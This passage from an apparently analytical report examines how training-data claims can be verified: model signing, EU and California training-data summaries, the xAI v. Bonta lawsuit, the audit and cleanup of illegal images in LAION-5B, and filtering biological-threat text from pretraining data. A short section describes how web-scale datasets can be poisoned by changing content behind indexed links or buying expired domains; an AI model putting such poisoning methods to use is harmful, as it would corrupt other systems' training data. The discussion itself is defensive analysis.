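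They propose digital signatures to address a different problem, that someone may alter or replace a model between its publisher and its users. Attackers have uploaded models under names resembling those of well-known organisations. Researchers also found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which could have let outsiders upload files in the owners' names.

The proposal uses Sigstore, an existing system for signing open-source software. The publisher creates a temporary pair of cryptographic keys, one private and one public, and proves control of an online identity, such as an email account. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the public key to that identity. The publisher signs the model with the private key, and the signature goes into a public log that nobody can edit afterwards. Users can then check that they have the same file as everyone else and that it came from the stated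 publisher. Publishers can watch the log for signatures they did not make.

A publisher could sign a data card in the same way, together with a hash of the dataset. An auditor would then know who made the statement, which files it describes, and that neither has changed since. The signature would still be valid if the card stated that the corpus contained no personal data when it actually contained thousands of bank statements. It would also be valid if the publisher had trained the model on a different corpus. Ruling that out would require the more demanding cryptographic methods for proving which data produced a set of weights.

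Low adoption is another obstacle. Hugging Face lets users sign uploads, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research showing that fewer than 2% of its models are signed. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) warn more generally in *Don't Trust the Process* that technical verification methods leave loopholes for dishonest developers and so lead to misplaced trust. A "verified" badge beside a signed data card could easily do this if readers assumed that the card's contents had been verified.

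### Documentation as a record

The best argument for documentation is that it commits a developer to statements that others can later use against the developer. For example, the SMIRK team's published figures showed that one of its tests was more lenient than the requirement. Signing the documentation strengthens it, because the developer cannot easily deny making the statements or quietly change them.

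In *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) warn companies that their training data summaries and transparency reports may now be compared with what they tell investors, customers and the public. A company whose statements conflict risks lawsuits and action by regulators. An opponent could point out the conflict without seeing the training data, but this would show only that at least one of the statements was wrong.

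This defence works for precise statements. If a datasheet gives the share of documents in each language, a court's expert who later obtains the corpus can check whether the figures are true. Nobody could check a statement as broad as Anthropic's about what its crawlers may encounter. The legal risk may even encourage vagueness. Gebru and colleagues acknowledged that a datasheet can expose its creators to legal risk. Longpre and colleagues describe "perverse incentives" that keep companies from disclosing their data, and suggest that lawmakers consider legal protection for companies that give the necessary information to regulators and the public.

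Someone must also be able to investigate a suspicious statement. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that existing privacy and consumer protection agencies probably can't do this because they lack expertise in AI. It recommends that disclosure rules create the authorities and technical systems needed to check companies' disclosures, and that they require unverifiable disclosures only if they also set up a process to support them.

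## The public summaries required by the European Union and California

Two laws now require AI developers to publish a description of their training data. Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act has applied since August 2025, and California's AB 2013 since January 2026. Both set a fixed list of questions, so outsiders can see which ones a developer hasn't answered. Other laws forbid some material, but these two don't limit what the data may contain, so a developer could comply with almost any corpus if it describes the corpus adequately.

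### The European form

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. The summary must use a form from the AI Office, which enforces these rules within the European Commission. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form and its instructions. The summary must cover every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning. Developers of free, open models must publish one too.

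The main aim of the summaries is to help people exercise their legal rights, for example as copyright holders or as people whose personal data a developer has collected. The Commission also expects them to help researchers study risks in the data. The table lists the main fields and OpenAI's answers for GPT-6 Astra.

| Field | What the developer must give | Answer for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Size | One of three ranges each for text, images, audio and video | Highest range for all four |
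| General characteristics | Types of content, latest collection date, languages | Broad descriptions |
| Public datasets | Names of the "large" ones, and a general description of the rest | Names Common Crawl and describes the rest by type |
| Licensed data | Yes or no, and the type of media | Neither; OpenAI added a third box, "Other" |
| Other private datasets | Yes or no, and names only if already publicly known | Yes, with no names |
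| Crawled data | Crawler's name and behaviour, dates, kinds of site, and a list of the top domains | Names GPTBot and gives kinds of site, but no domains |
| User data | Yes or no for use of the model, and for the company's other products | No for the model, yes for other products, including ChatGPT |
| Synthetic data | Yes or no, and the models that generated it | Yes, naming three earlier models |
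| Other sources | Yes or no, and a description | Yes, including work by hired professionals |
| Processing | Measures to respect copyright opt-outs and to remove illegal content | Obeys robots.txt; filtering "may include" four methods |

The size ranges are very wide. The middle range for text runs from one billion to 10 trillion tokens, so it would include both Open-1B's 450 billion tokens and Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion. Maynard finds in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that the ranges often group very different models together, although the questions about sources reveal differences between developers. The Commission chose the ranges deliberately and, to protect trade secrets, does not ask for the exact mix of sources. An auditor would need that mix to check most coverage claims.

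The rule for public datasets is more precise. A dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type used in training, measured after filtering. At most 33 datasets can pass that threshold, so the list stays short. But if a developer used 10 trillion tokens of public text, a dataset of up to 300 billion tokens could go unnamed. That may be acceptable to a copyright holder looking for the main sources, but the list is less useful for safety because even a few documents can matter.

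For crawled pages, the developer must list the top 10% of domains (such as example.com), ranked by how much content came from each. Small companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. This list is probably the most useful field for an auditor, because anyone with the corpus and its web addresses could recompute it. However, it covers only pages that the developer crawled or had someone crawl on its behalf. The form treats Common Crawl as a public dataset, so a developer that took all its web text from there could comply without listing any domains.

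The field's instructions call for a list of domain names. OpenAI did use its own crawler, but it listed kinds of site instead, such as patent repositories and government resources. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) lists nearly the same kinds in nearly the same order, and both answers end with "region-specific portals". Anyone can see that the domain names are missing without access to the corpus. The companies might defend their answers by citing the phrase "summarised narrative form" in the Commission's notice, but the field's own instructions are clearer.

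An auditor could test little of what the processing fields require. Developers need only describe their measures against illegal content in general terms, without giving filter settings or recall. OpenAI writes that its measures "may include" automated filtering, keyword rules, matching against hashes of known files, and classifiers, a statement that would be true whichever of these it used.

OpenAI also states that the summary's descriptions of data types and quantities apply to all later releases in the model's lifecycle. Some of those releases may use data collected after OpenAI published the summary in September 2026. Developers must update a summary every six months if further training changes its content, or sooner if the change is significant, so the statement should not remain unrevised for long.

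### What regulators can see

The AI Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. Under Annex XI, this documentation must include where the training data came from, how many data points there are, how the developer obtained, selected and filtered them, and how it looked for unsuitable sources and biases. This covers much of what is missing from the public form, but the public has no right to see it.

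The EU's voluntary Code of Practice includes a standard form for this documentation. OpenAI has signed the code. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) notes that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and declined the transparency chapter. xAI still has to meet the Act's requirements another way.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, as *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) explains in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. A missing or inadequate summary can cost a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

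The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the companies.

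These powers are considerable, but the Commission plans to use them narrowly for the summaries. The AI Office may verify that a developer has filled in the form correctly. It will not assess the data work by work or check whether the developer used specific content. The Office could therefore find that a domain list is missing without detecting that a completed one is false.

The office could compare a summary with the technical documentation, but the same company writes both. The complaint and whistleblower tools that the office has launched seem more likely to reveal a false statement, since an employee who worked on the corpus may know what was in it.

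Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If they cannot recover some of the information, or if recovering it would be a disproportionate burden, they may omit it and justify the omission in the summary. The Commission thus accepts that some developers no longer have adequate records of their training data.

### Eighty summaries and their grades

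The duty had little visible effect on large developers at first. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries and found four, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, SpeakLeash and Bria AI, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. In March, the same researchers argued in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that well-funded companies could surely do what small open-source teams had already done.

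Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* offers two explanations for the delay. Developers may have been waiting for someone else to publish first, since nobody could fine them before August 2026. They may also have been reluctant to admit that they all train on essentially the same public data. The timing of later summaries fits the first explanation. By 7 August, five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin had found 39 summaries (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026).

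By December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page listed 80 summaries, 64 of which the lab had graded. The page also listed 46 models that appeared to need a summary but for which the lab could find none. OpenAI, for example, had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna, but the lab found none for GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra. The lab calls this second list preliminary. Summaries are hard to find because developers publish them in different places and under different titles.

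Blankvoort and colleagues developed the grading method. They split the form into 242 small checks, so the provider's name and contact details, for instance, are separate checks. An evaluator gives each check 1, 0.5 or 0, and more important checks carry more weight. The results produce two grades. Transparency reflects whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. Usefulness reflects whether people can find the document, understand it and act on it. The table shows a selection.

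| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
| Aleph Alpha | Kolibri-1 | A+ | C+ |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
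| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | D | F |

Eleven of the 64 summaries received B+ or better for usefulness, and 27 received D+ or worse. Small European and open-source developers hold most of the top places, and some of them publish their data anyway. For example, the Swiss AI Initiative (2026) describes the training data for Apertus 1.5 as fully transparent and reproducible, so readers can check its summary against the corpus. Summaries of closed models tend to be much less informative, although they are the only description of the data that most people will ever get.

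The grades measure the quality of the documents but don't verify that they are true. Correctness is one of the criteria, but the evaluators had no access to the closed corpora and could judge it only from what the developers had published. Hugging Face's summary for SmolLM3 lost marks for correctness in the section on synthetic data, which listed some model names in the wrong field. A developer that invented a plausible list of datasets and domains could score higher than an honest one that left the fields blank.

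The grades also do not measure legal compliance. The evaluators treat optional fields as mandatory to reward developers who volunteer more, so a summary that meets every legal requirement can still lose marks. They ignore questions that do not apply. Bria AI, for example, trained its Bria 3.2 image model only on licensed data, which the form asks very little about, and its summary scored 95% for usefulness without identifying the licensed works.

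The scoring has had limited testing. For the first five summaries, one person scored each document and a second checked the result, so there is no measure of how closely two independent scorers would agree. Blankvoort and colleagues acknowledge that they had not yet tested the method with copyright holders or other intended readers. Small differences between grades probably mean little, but the gap between Apertus and most of the large developers is too wide to be explained by scoring error.

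### California's 12 topics

AB 2013 applies to anyone who builds a generative AI system for public use in California, or who substantially modifies one, including by fine-tuning. It covers systems released since January 2022, except some security, aviation and defence systems. It does not exempt small companies or open models.

The developer must post documentation on its website before releasing a system. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the 12 topics the documentation must cover. The table pairs these topics with the answers in OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, which is only a few paragraphs long.

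| Topic | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, partners, users, trainers and researchers |
| How the data serve the system's purpose | They help it understand language and the world |
| Number of data points | "Trillions of tokens" |
| Types of data | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
| Copyright, other intellectual property, or public domain | May include copyrighted data; some is in the public domain |
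| Whether the developer bought or licensed data | Some comes through partnerships |
| Personal information | May include some |
| Aggregate consumer information | May include some |
| Cleaning and processing, and the reasons | "A variety of techniques", to improve performance and accuracy |
| When the developer collected the data | From about 2018, and still continuing |
| When it first used the data | 2021 |
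| Synthetic data | Yes |

OpenAI's statement covers nearly every topic but commits the company to very little. It describes all the company's systems together, so readers cannot tell which data trained which model. An auditor with full access could not disprove the claim that the data "may include" personal information, whether the corpus contained a million home addresses or none. Popular AI reports that xAI's California disclosure also names only broad groups of sources.

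The dates are more specific, and readers can compare them with OpenAI's other statements. In its EU summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives the collection period for crawled data as approximately March 2013 to May 2026. This period begins five years before the California date and before OpenAI existed. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the use of older pages crawled by another company, but neither document includes one.

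Other developers may settle for a similar level of detail. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) notes that many appeared to be waiting for OpenAI and Anthropic to post their statements and would probably base their own on them.

AB 2013 itself sets no penalty. Popular AI cites a legislative analysis that identifies California's Unfair Competition Law as a likely route for enforcement, and reports that the state's justice department has asked for money to monitor compliance. Nobody has to audit the disclosures, but California passed two broader AI audit laws in 2026, AB 1405 and SB 813. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), these laws make California the third state with a framework for independent verification of AI. Auditors working under that framework would be natural candidates to check training data claims,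 but they would need access to the corpus.

### xAI v. Bonta

On 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect, xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop the state from enforcing the law. The company's main objections concern trade secrets and free speech.

xAI argues that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", a line quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* describes an example from the complaint. If OpenAI learned that xAI was training on an important dataset that OpenAI lacked, it would almost certainly acquire the same one. xAI says that even a partial account of its sources could help rivals in this way, and that forcing it to give one would amount to taking its property.

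California replies that the law requires high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. LawAI, a research institute that studies AI law, also doubts that the required summary would reveal much of value. If xAI had a new method for choosing training documents, for example, it could disclose that it filters its data without explaining how.

The objection is strongest for particular datasets, especially ones that a rival could buy, and weak for broad categories. xAI's EU summary for Grok 4.5, dated July 2026, reports using all six categories of source on the form, and the company published it while arguing in court that California was demanding too much. The summary does not settle the case, because xAI also objects to what the state might demand later. Under section 3111 of the California Civil Code, the documentation must cover the listed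 topics but is "not limited to" them.

xAI objects on free speech grounds that California is forcing it to speak about how it builds its Grok models. The First Amendment restricts compelled speech as well as censorship, but courts are more lenient when a law requires factual statements about a product. xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, which would require the state to show that the law is closely fitted to a compelling interest. California says the summaries are ordinary product information that helps people compare systems and see where their biases might come from. LawAI points out that this defence is weakened because the law does not require developers to report on bias.

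In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's training-transparency law while xAI's case against it continued. He treated the disclosures as probably commercial speech, which receives less protection, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. He wrote that the law gives the public information it needs to decide whether to use or rely on a model (quoted in the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

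xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November 2026. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. It is deciding only whether to suspend the law for xAI in the meantime, so the constitutional questions will remain open either way.

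The outcome could affect other safety laws. xAI wants to limit the lenient test to disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale. LawAI warns that this limit would cast doubt on many AI transparency rules, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and potentially on disclosure rules in areas such as finance and the environment.

Several groups have asked the court to uphold the law. On its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) page, the Knight Institute argues that AI companies control most of the information about their own systems, and that transparency laws can break this monopoly. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports on a brief by two AI policy groups and prominent researchers, who warn that undisclosed training data can hide personal information, illegal material and test questions that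 have leaked into the corpus.

AB 2013 would do little to expose most of these serious problems. None of its 12 topics covers whether the data included test questions or whether the developer searched for illegal images. A company can apparently address the topic of personal information by saying that its data may include some.

### How much detail to require

Critics of the European form want it to require more. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* objects to the long grace periods and warns that developers might present new models as updates of old ones to delay publication. Blankvoort and colleagues, whose work Mozilla funded, want fewer free-text answers, more fixed fields, and a central website for all the summaries. Fixed fields would probably help auditors most, since a field that accepted only domain names would have rejected the answers from OpenAI and xAI.

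The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025) would go much further on copyright. As introduced in February 2025, it would let copyright owners sue a developer that failed to give them the required list of training materials, for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever was greater. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes the bill, arguing that developers have no practical way to list every copyrighted work. In *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*, the group's account of the bill's delay in July 2025, Mullin (2025) calls the bill a threat to small developers.

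The practical objection has some force, because copyright arises automatically when someone writes or draws something original. A large share of an ordinary web corpus is therefore under copyright, and few pages carry reliable information about who owns them. Tracing the owners by hand, as Mahari and colleagues traced licences, is not feasible at that scale. The work would also burden small developers most, and they currently publish the best summaries.

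Large developers also object, but for different reasons. In December 2025, OpenAI's copyright policy counsel, Mark Gray, told California lawmakers that they shouldn't require developers to tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data. Wu (2025) reports in *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* that Gray pointed instead to the company's growing cooperation with copyright holders, such as its contract with the Associated Press.

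The Commission recommends that developers tell copyright holders, on request, whether they scraped and used content from a particular domain. This is a workable middle course between disclosing broad categories and listing every work. A developer that has kept the web addresses of its documents can answer with a simple search, and an auditor with the corpus can repeat it. The search would not find copies of an article on other websites, and the recommendation is voluntary. But it would give a newspaper or an illustrator with their own website a definite answer, which neither law now guarantees.

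Will Orr, who has studied how people create machine learning datasets, argues that the reasons for choosing data matter more than a list of its contents. This is often true for safety. A list of domains does not show whether a developer left out medical forums to protect privacy, to improve test scores or by mistake, and the reason affects what the developer is likely to do with the next model.

The EU form leaves out most of these reasons. Its section on processing covers copyright and illegal content, and expressly excludes choices made to improve a model's capability. California requires developers to explain why they clean their data, and OpenAI cited performance and accuracy. To check such an answer, an auditor would need records made when the data was cleaned, such as the results of training small models with and without the discarded documents.

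## The discovery of illegal images in the LAION-5B corpus

The European form asks developers how they removed illegal content, but outsiders can rarely check whether the measures worked. They could check LAION-5B, a public dataset for training image models. Its makers had tried to filter out illegal content, but in 2023 a researcher at Stanford University found that the dataset still linked to child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

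### What LAION published

LAION is a non-profit organisation based in Germany. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how LAION's volunteers took image addresses from Common Crawl, together with the short descriptions that websites provide for people who cannot see the images. They downloaded the images and used CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a picture and a text match, to discard poor matches. This removed about 90% of some 50 billion images and left 5.85 billion image-caption pairs.

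Each entry in the dataset consists of a web address, a caption, the image's dimensions and several scores, including the estimated probability that the image is sexually explicit. LAION did not distribute the images, so developers who wanted to train a model had to download them from the original websites. The datasheet for *LAION-5B* estimates that this would take ten computers about a week. Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, was trained on parts of the dataset.

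The paper covers the removal of illegal content in one sentence, which mentions CLIP but gives no threshold or recall. After the Stanford findings, LAION (2023) referred readers to a fuller description written two years earlier for a smaller dataset, LAION-400M. In that description, *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET*, Schuhmann (2021) explains that CLIP first tagged images that were or might be explicit. Later steps removed a tagged image if its caption, or CLIP's classification of the image, related to children. An illegal image that the first step failed to tag would therefore stay in the dataset.

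Schuhmann also reports a hand check of 3,456 entries from LAION-400M. Twelve were explicit, and the tag had caught four of them. The sample is small and includes only entries that survived the filter, but a recall of one third should have been a warning. Schuhmann reasoned that the errors were not an issue because explicit images made up less than 1% of the data. That is reasonable if the aim is a mostly clean dataset, but 1% of 400 million is four million images. For LAION-5B, the team trained new classifiers, one of which caught 96% of explicit images in a test. The team gave no such figure for illegal images.

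LAION did not promise that the dataset was free of illegal images. Schuhmann and colleagues warn that harmful images are likely to pass automated filters. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) quotes a 2021 chat message in which LAION's lead engineer, Richard Vencu, wrote that there was "no guarantee all of them are out". LAION's claim to have excluded illegal images therefore described its filtering, and a developer would have been mistaken to read it as a claim about what the corpus contained.

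### How the audit worked

Schuhmann and colleagues presented the release as outsiders' first chance to audit a dataset of this size. Early attempts were informal. In August 2022 someone reported a suspicious caption to Hugging Face, which hosted the dataset. According to 404 Media, a LAION engineer replied seven months later that the link was dead and the team had removed it anyway. Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, Margaret Mitchell, wrote that people had spent a lot of time looking for illegal images and had found none.

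Their failure to find illegal images was only weak evidence that the corpus contained none. The links that LAION eventually removed made up about one entry in 2.6 million, so a random sample of 30,000 would almost certainly have included none of them. An auditor had to know where to look, and had to search without viewing the images, because most American researchers may not lawfully view them.

David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, began work in September 2023 after a tip from the AI researcher Alex Champandard. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) combined several methods, which Thiel explained step by step in an interview with Hendrix, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023).

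He first used LAION's own scores to select the entries most likely to be explicit. He then sent their addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches an image and compares its perceptual hash with those of known abuse images. A perceptual hash is a fingerprint that changes little when someone resizes or recompresses the picture. The service accepted five requests a second by default, so checking the full index would have taken about 37 years.

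Thiel then passed the matching addresses to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), a charity whose staff are allowed to view such material and could reject false matches. Thiel used the confirmed cases to search for entries with similar content. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that, in one segment of the dataset, the search began with 27 matches and produced 2,773 further candidates, of which 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA matched 88 of these, representing 43 different images.

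Two more checks covered images that PhotoDNA might miss. A classifier from the child-safety group Thorn screened for abuse images that were not yet on any list, and C3P reviewed its strongest results. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children also gave Thiel access to exact hashes of known images, which he compared with the hashes in the dataset's metadata. This comparison could identify images even when their links were dead, but only if they were unaltered copies.

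### Why the count was a lower bound

The audit identified 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, and outside bodies confirmed 1,008 of them. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that Thiel examined more than 32 million entries, or about 0.5% of the dataset. He deliberately chose the most suspicious entries, so the count cannot be scaled up to estimate a total for the whole dataset.

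Thiel called the result a significant undercount because the lists of known images are incomplete, many links had died, he had no copy of the images as they were when LAION first processed them, and classifiers for explicit content make mistakes. About 30% of the links he checked were dead. If abuse images had disappeared at the same rate as everything else, the 1,008 live ones would imply about 1,440 originally. Thiel expected them to disappear faster, since child-protection groups work to have them taken down. He told Hendrix his "gut feeling" was that the true number was two to five times what he had found.

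### Withdrawal and Re-LAION-5B

LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. It planned to restore them in January but did not do so until 30 August 2024. LAION (2024) complains in its account of the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, that it learned of the findings from Bloomberg and could have acted sooner if Stanford had told it directly. Thiel confirmed to 404 Media that he had not contacted LAION beforehand. The complaint is reasonable, since security researchers usually warn the people responsible before they publish.

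An earlier warning had given LAION the means to clean the dataset. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) had shown in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that the content behind links can change after a dataset's makers index them. They told the maintainers privately and recommended publishing a hash of every image so that users could detect changes. LAION computed these hashes in early 2023. A year later, it could compare them with lists of known abuse images without opening any links.

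| Source of the list | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation (UK) | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |

LAION reports that it removed 2,236 links in total. The three rows add up to 2,861, so some links presumably matched more than one list. The lists from the two child-protection organisations together matched at most 1,147 links, so at least 1,089, nearly half the total, matched only the short list from Thiel's audit. Some of those may be false alarms, but the comparison suggests that 16 million exact hashes missed a large share of what a targeted search with perceptual hashes had found.

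LAION's description of 2,236 as a "strict upper bound" on links to potential CSAM known to its partners is hard to accept, because exact matching cannot find a resized copy of a known image and no list contains images that nobody has reported. LAION also argues that the true figure is lower because many of the links are probably dead. Dead links matter for someone who downloads the dataset today, but much less for a model trained in 2022, because LAION could compute an image's hash only if the link had once led to the image.

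LAION's main claim about Re-LAION-5B, that the dataset contains no links to suspected CSAM known to the two organisations as of July 2024, is better founded. The claim identifies the lists and the date, and a body that holds both the lists and LAION's hashes could repeat the comparison. The claim would be more precise if LAION specified that the matching was exact, since a reader could easily take "known" to include altered copies.

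Besides using hashes, LAION removed from the main research version about 65 million entries that had suspicious words in their captions and high scores for explicit content. A stricter version leaves out about 176 million entries, including most explicit images. LAION also deleted links reported by Human Rights Watch that might expose private information about children. The new total is 5.53 billion entries, roughly 320 million fewer than the original, and the removals that LAION lists do not account for the whole difference.

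### Why a removal log cannot be public

Developers who correct a dataset normally publish a list of what they removed, but here such a list would direct people to the abuse images. Thiel told Hendrix that he had first hoped to just delete the bad entries, but became less optimistic when he realised that the datasets' version history would record every deletion.

LAION removed the 2,236 links along with tens of millions of others, so that comparing the two versions does not single them out. This protects victims, but the public cannot verify the removal. The developer could give a confidential log to an organisation that may lawfully handle it, such as C3P or the Internet Watch Foundation, which could then confirm publicly that the entries are gone. The Foundation has an agreement with British prosecutors that lets it view and hold such images for its work.

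The same legal limits apply to anyone who audits a corpus for this kind of content. A court's expert or contracted assessor with full access to the documents still could not simply open the suspicious ones. The auditor would need to send hashes or addresses to an authorised body, and the result would depend on that body's lists and capacity.

Checking for abuse images is easier while the developer is downloading the images. Thiel argues that LAION could have removed every known abuse image at that stage if it had worked with a child-safety organisation. LAION now recommends that anyone building a web dataset obtain hash lists from such organisations, because filters alone are not reliable enough. A specification could require this and name the lists, the date and the type of hash. The check would still not guarantee that the dataset contains no new or unreported abuse images.

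### Changing links, old copies and trained models

Even a thorough audit of LAION-5B could not establish exactly which images a given model had trained on. The datasheet does not guarantee that the linked images will persist, and LAION kept no archive of them. Carlini and colleagues also point out that anyone who buys an expired domain can put different images at the old addresses. Two developers who downloaded the dataset a year apart would therefore have different corpora.

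Publishing a hash for each image partly solves this. A developer can reject any download that does not match, and an auditor can check the files the developer kept. But Carlini and colleagues note that exact hashes also reject images with harmless changes, such as those a website has resized or re-encoded. Hashes also cannot restore a deleted image, so a developer who kept no copy cannot show it to the auditor.

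Withdrawing the index did not affect existing copies. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* warns that open datasets are hard to clean or stop from spreading when no central authority hosts the data. LAION urged users to delete their copies or clean them by comparing them with the new version, but it cannot know how many did. Thiel said nobody was quite sure how the law applied to research groups holding a few illegal images among billions.

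Trained models are even harder to recall. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that Stanford recommended withdrawing image generators trained on LAION-5B where feasible. Thiel limited this recommendation to models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures, and estimated that there were probably thousands of such models. Runway, which had released version 1.5, removed it from Hugging Face around the time that Re-LAION-5B appeared, but the removal did not affect copies on people's own computers.

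Stability AI, which funded Stable Diffusion's development, told The Register that it had trained its models on a filtered subset of LAION-5B, but did not say whether that subset had included any of the illegal images. Checking this would require developers' own records of which images they kept, because the public index lists only what they could have downloaded.

The effect of the illegal images on model behaviour is also uncertain. In a passage quoted by 404 Media, Thiel's report says the images do not necessarily influence a model's output drastically, because a model can combine what it has learned from legal adult material and ordinary pictures of children. The report says they probably have some influence, however, and that repeated copies are a particular concern because they reinforce the likeness of specific victims. Thiel told Hendrix that researchers still needed to study how the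 material had affected Stable Diffusion 1.5. Removing 2,236 links is worthwhile for the victims' sake whatever its effect on models, but it is poor evidence that a new model could not generate such images. Thiel therefore favoured broader exclusions, such as all explicit material or all images of children.

### Removals and opt-outs in open text corpora

Open text corpora avoid some of these problems. The Allen Institute distributes the text of its Olmo corpora and not just links, so an auditor can read a document even after the original page has changed or vanished. But the institute then also distributes any unlawful or private material that its filters missed. It has offered a form that people can use to request removal of their personal data from Dolma, the corpus behind earlier Olmo models. A removal changes the institute's hosted copy, but not earlier downloads or the weights of finished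 models.

Website owners often add an opt-out to robots.txt years after a crawler has copied their pages. Before training Apertus, the Swiss AI Initiative applied newer opt-outs retroactively, dropping pages from those sites even if the crawler had been allowed to copy them at the time. An auditor can test this if the team has kept the robots.txt files it used, because the rule determines whether each address should be excluded. The rule does not cover copies of a text on other sites that have not opted out.

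For deletion requests that arrive after training, the Swiss team provides a file of hashes that people running Apertus can use to filter personal data out of its answers. The team advises them to download an updated file every six months. The hashes let the team pass on the requests without publishing the data that people want removed, much as LAION matched abuse images without opening them. However, the filter does not change the model's weights, and anyone running the model can leave it off.

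## Removing biological-threat text from pretraining data

LAION could find known abuse images by comparing hashes. Hashes are much less useful for finding text that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the same facts can be worded in many ways. A developer who wants to keep such text out of a corpus has to define the subject and rely on software to recognise it. Several research groups have measured how this filtering affects what a model can do.

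*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by EleutherAI (a non-profit AI research group), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, is the most complete test. The researchers trained language models from scratch with the same design and settings and changed only the data, so the filter is the likely cause of any difference in what the models know.

### How the filter worked

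The team used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself. The test comes with 24,453 scientific papers that contain such knowledge and 66,360 papers on general biology. Using this stand-in instead of real weapons information let the team describe their methods openly.

The first stage of the filter was a keyword list. A language model read 15,231 of the target papers, picked out scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text, and checked each term again. The team kept a term only if target papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in the two sets of papers, which left 6,178 terms. A program then searched all 410 million pretraining documents and cleared the 91.58% that contained fewer than two of the terms.

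The second stage was a classifier, a small language model fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. It scored the remaining documents in chunks, estimating the probability that each chunk was on the target subject. The filter removed a document if any chunk scored above 0.0105, a threshold low enough to reduce the number of relevant documents missed but produce many false alarms.

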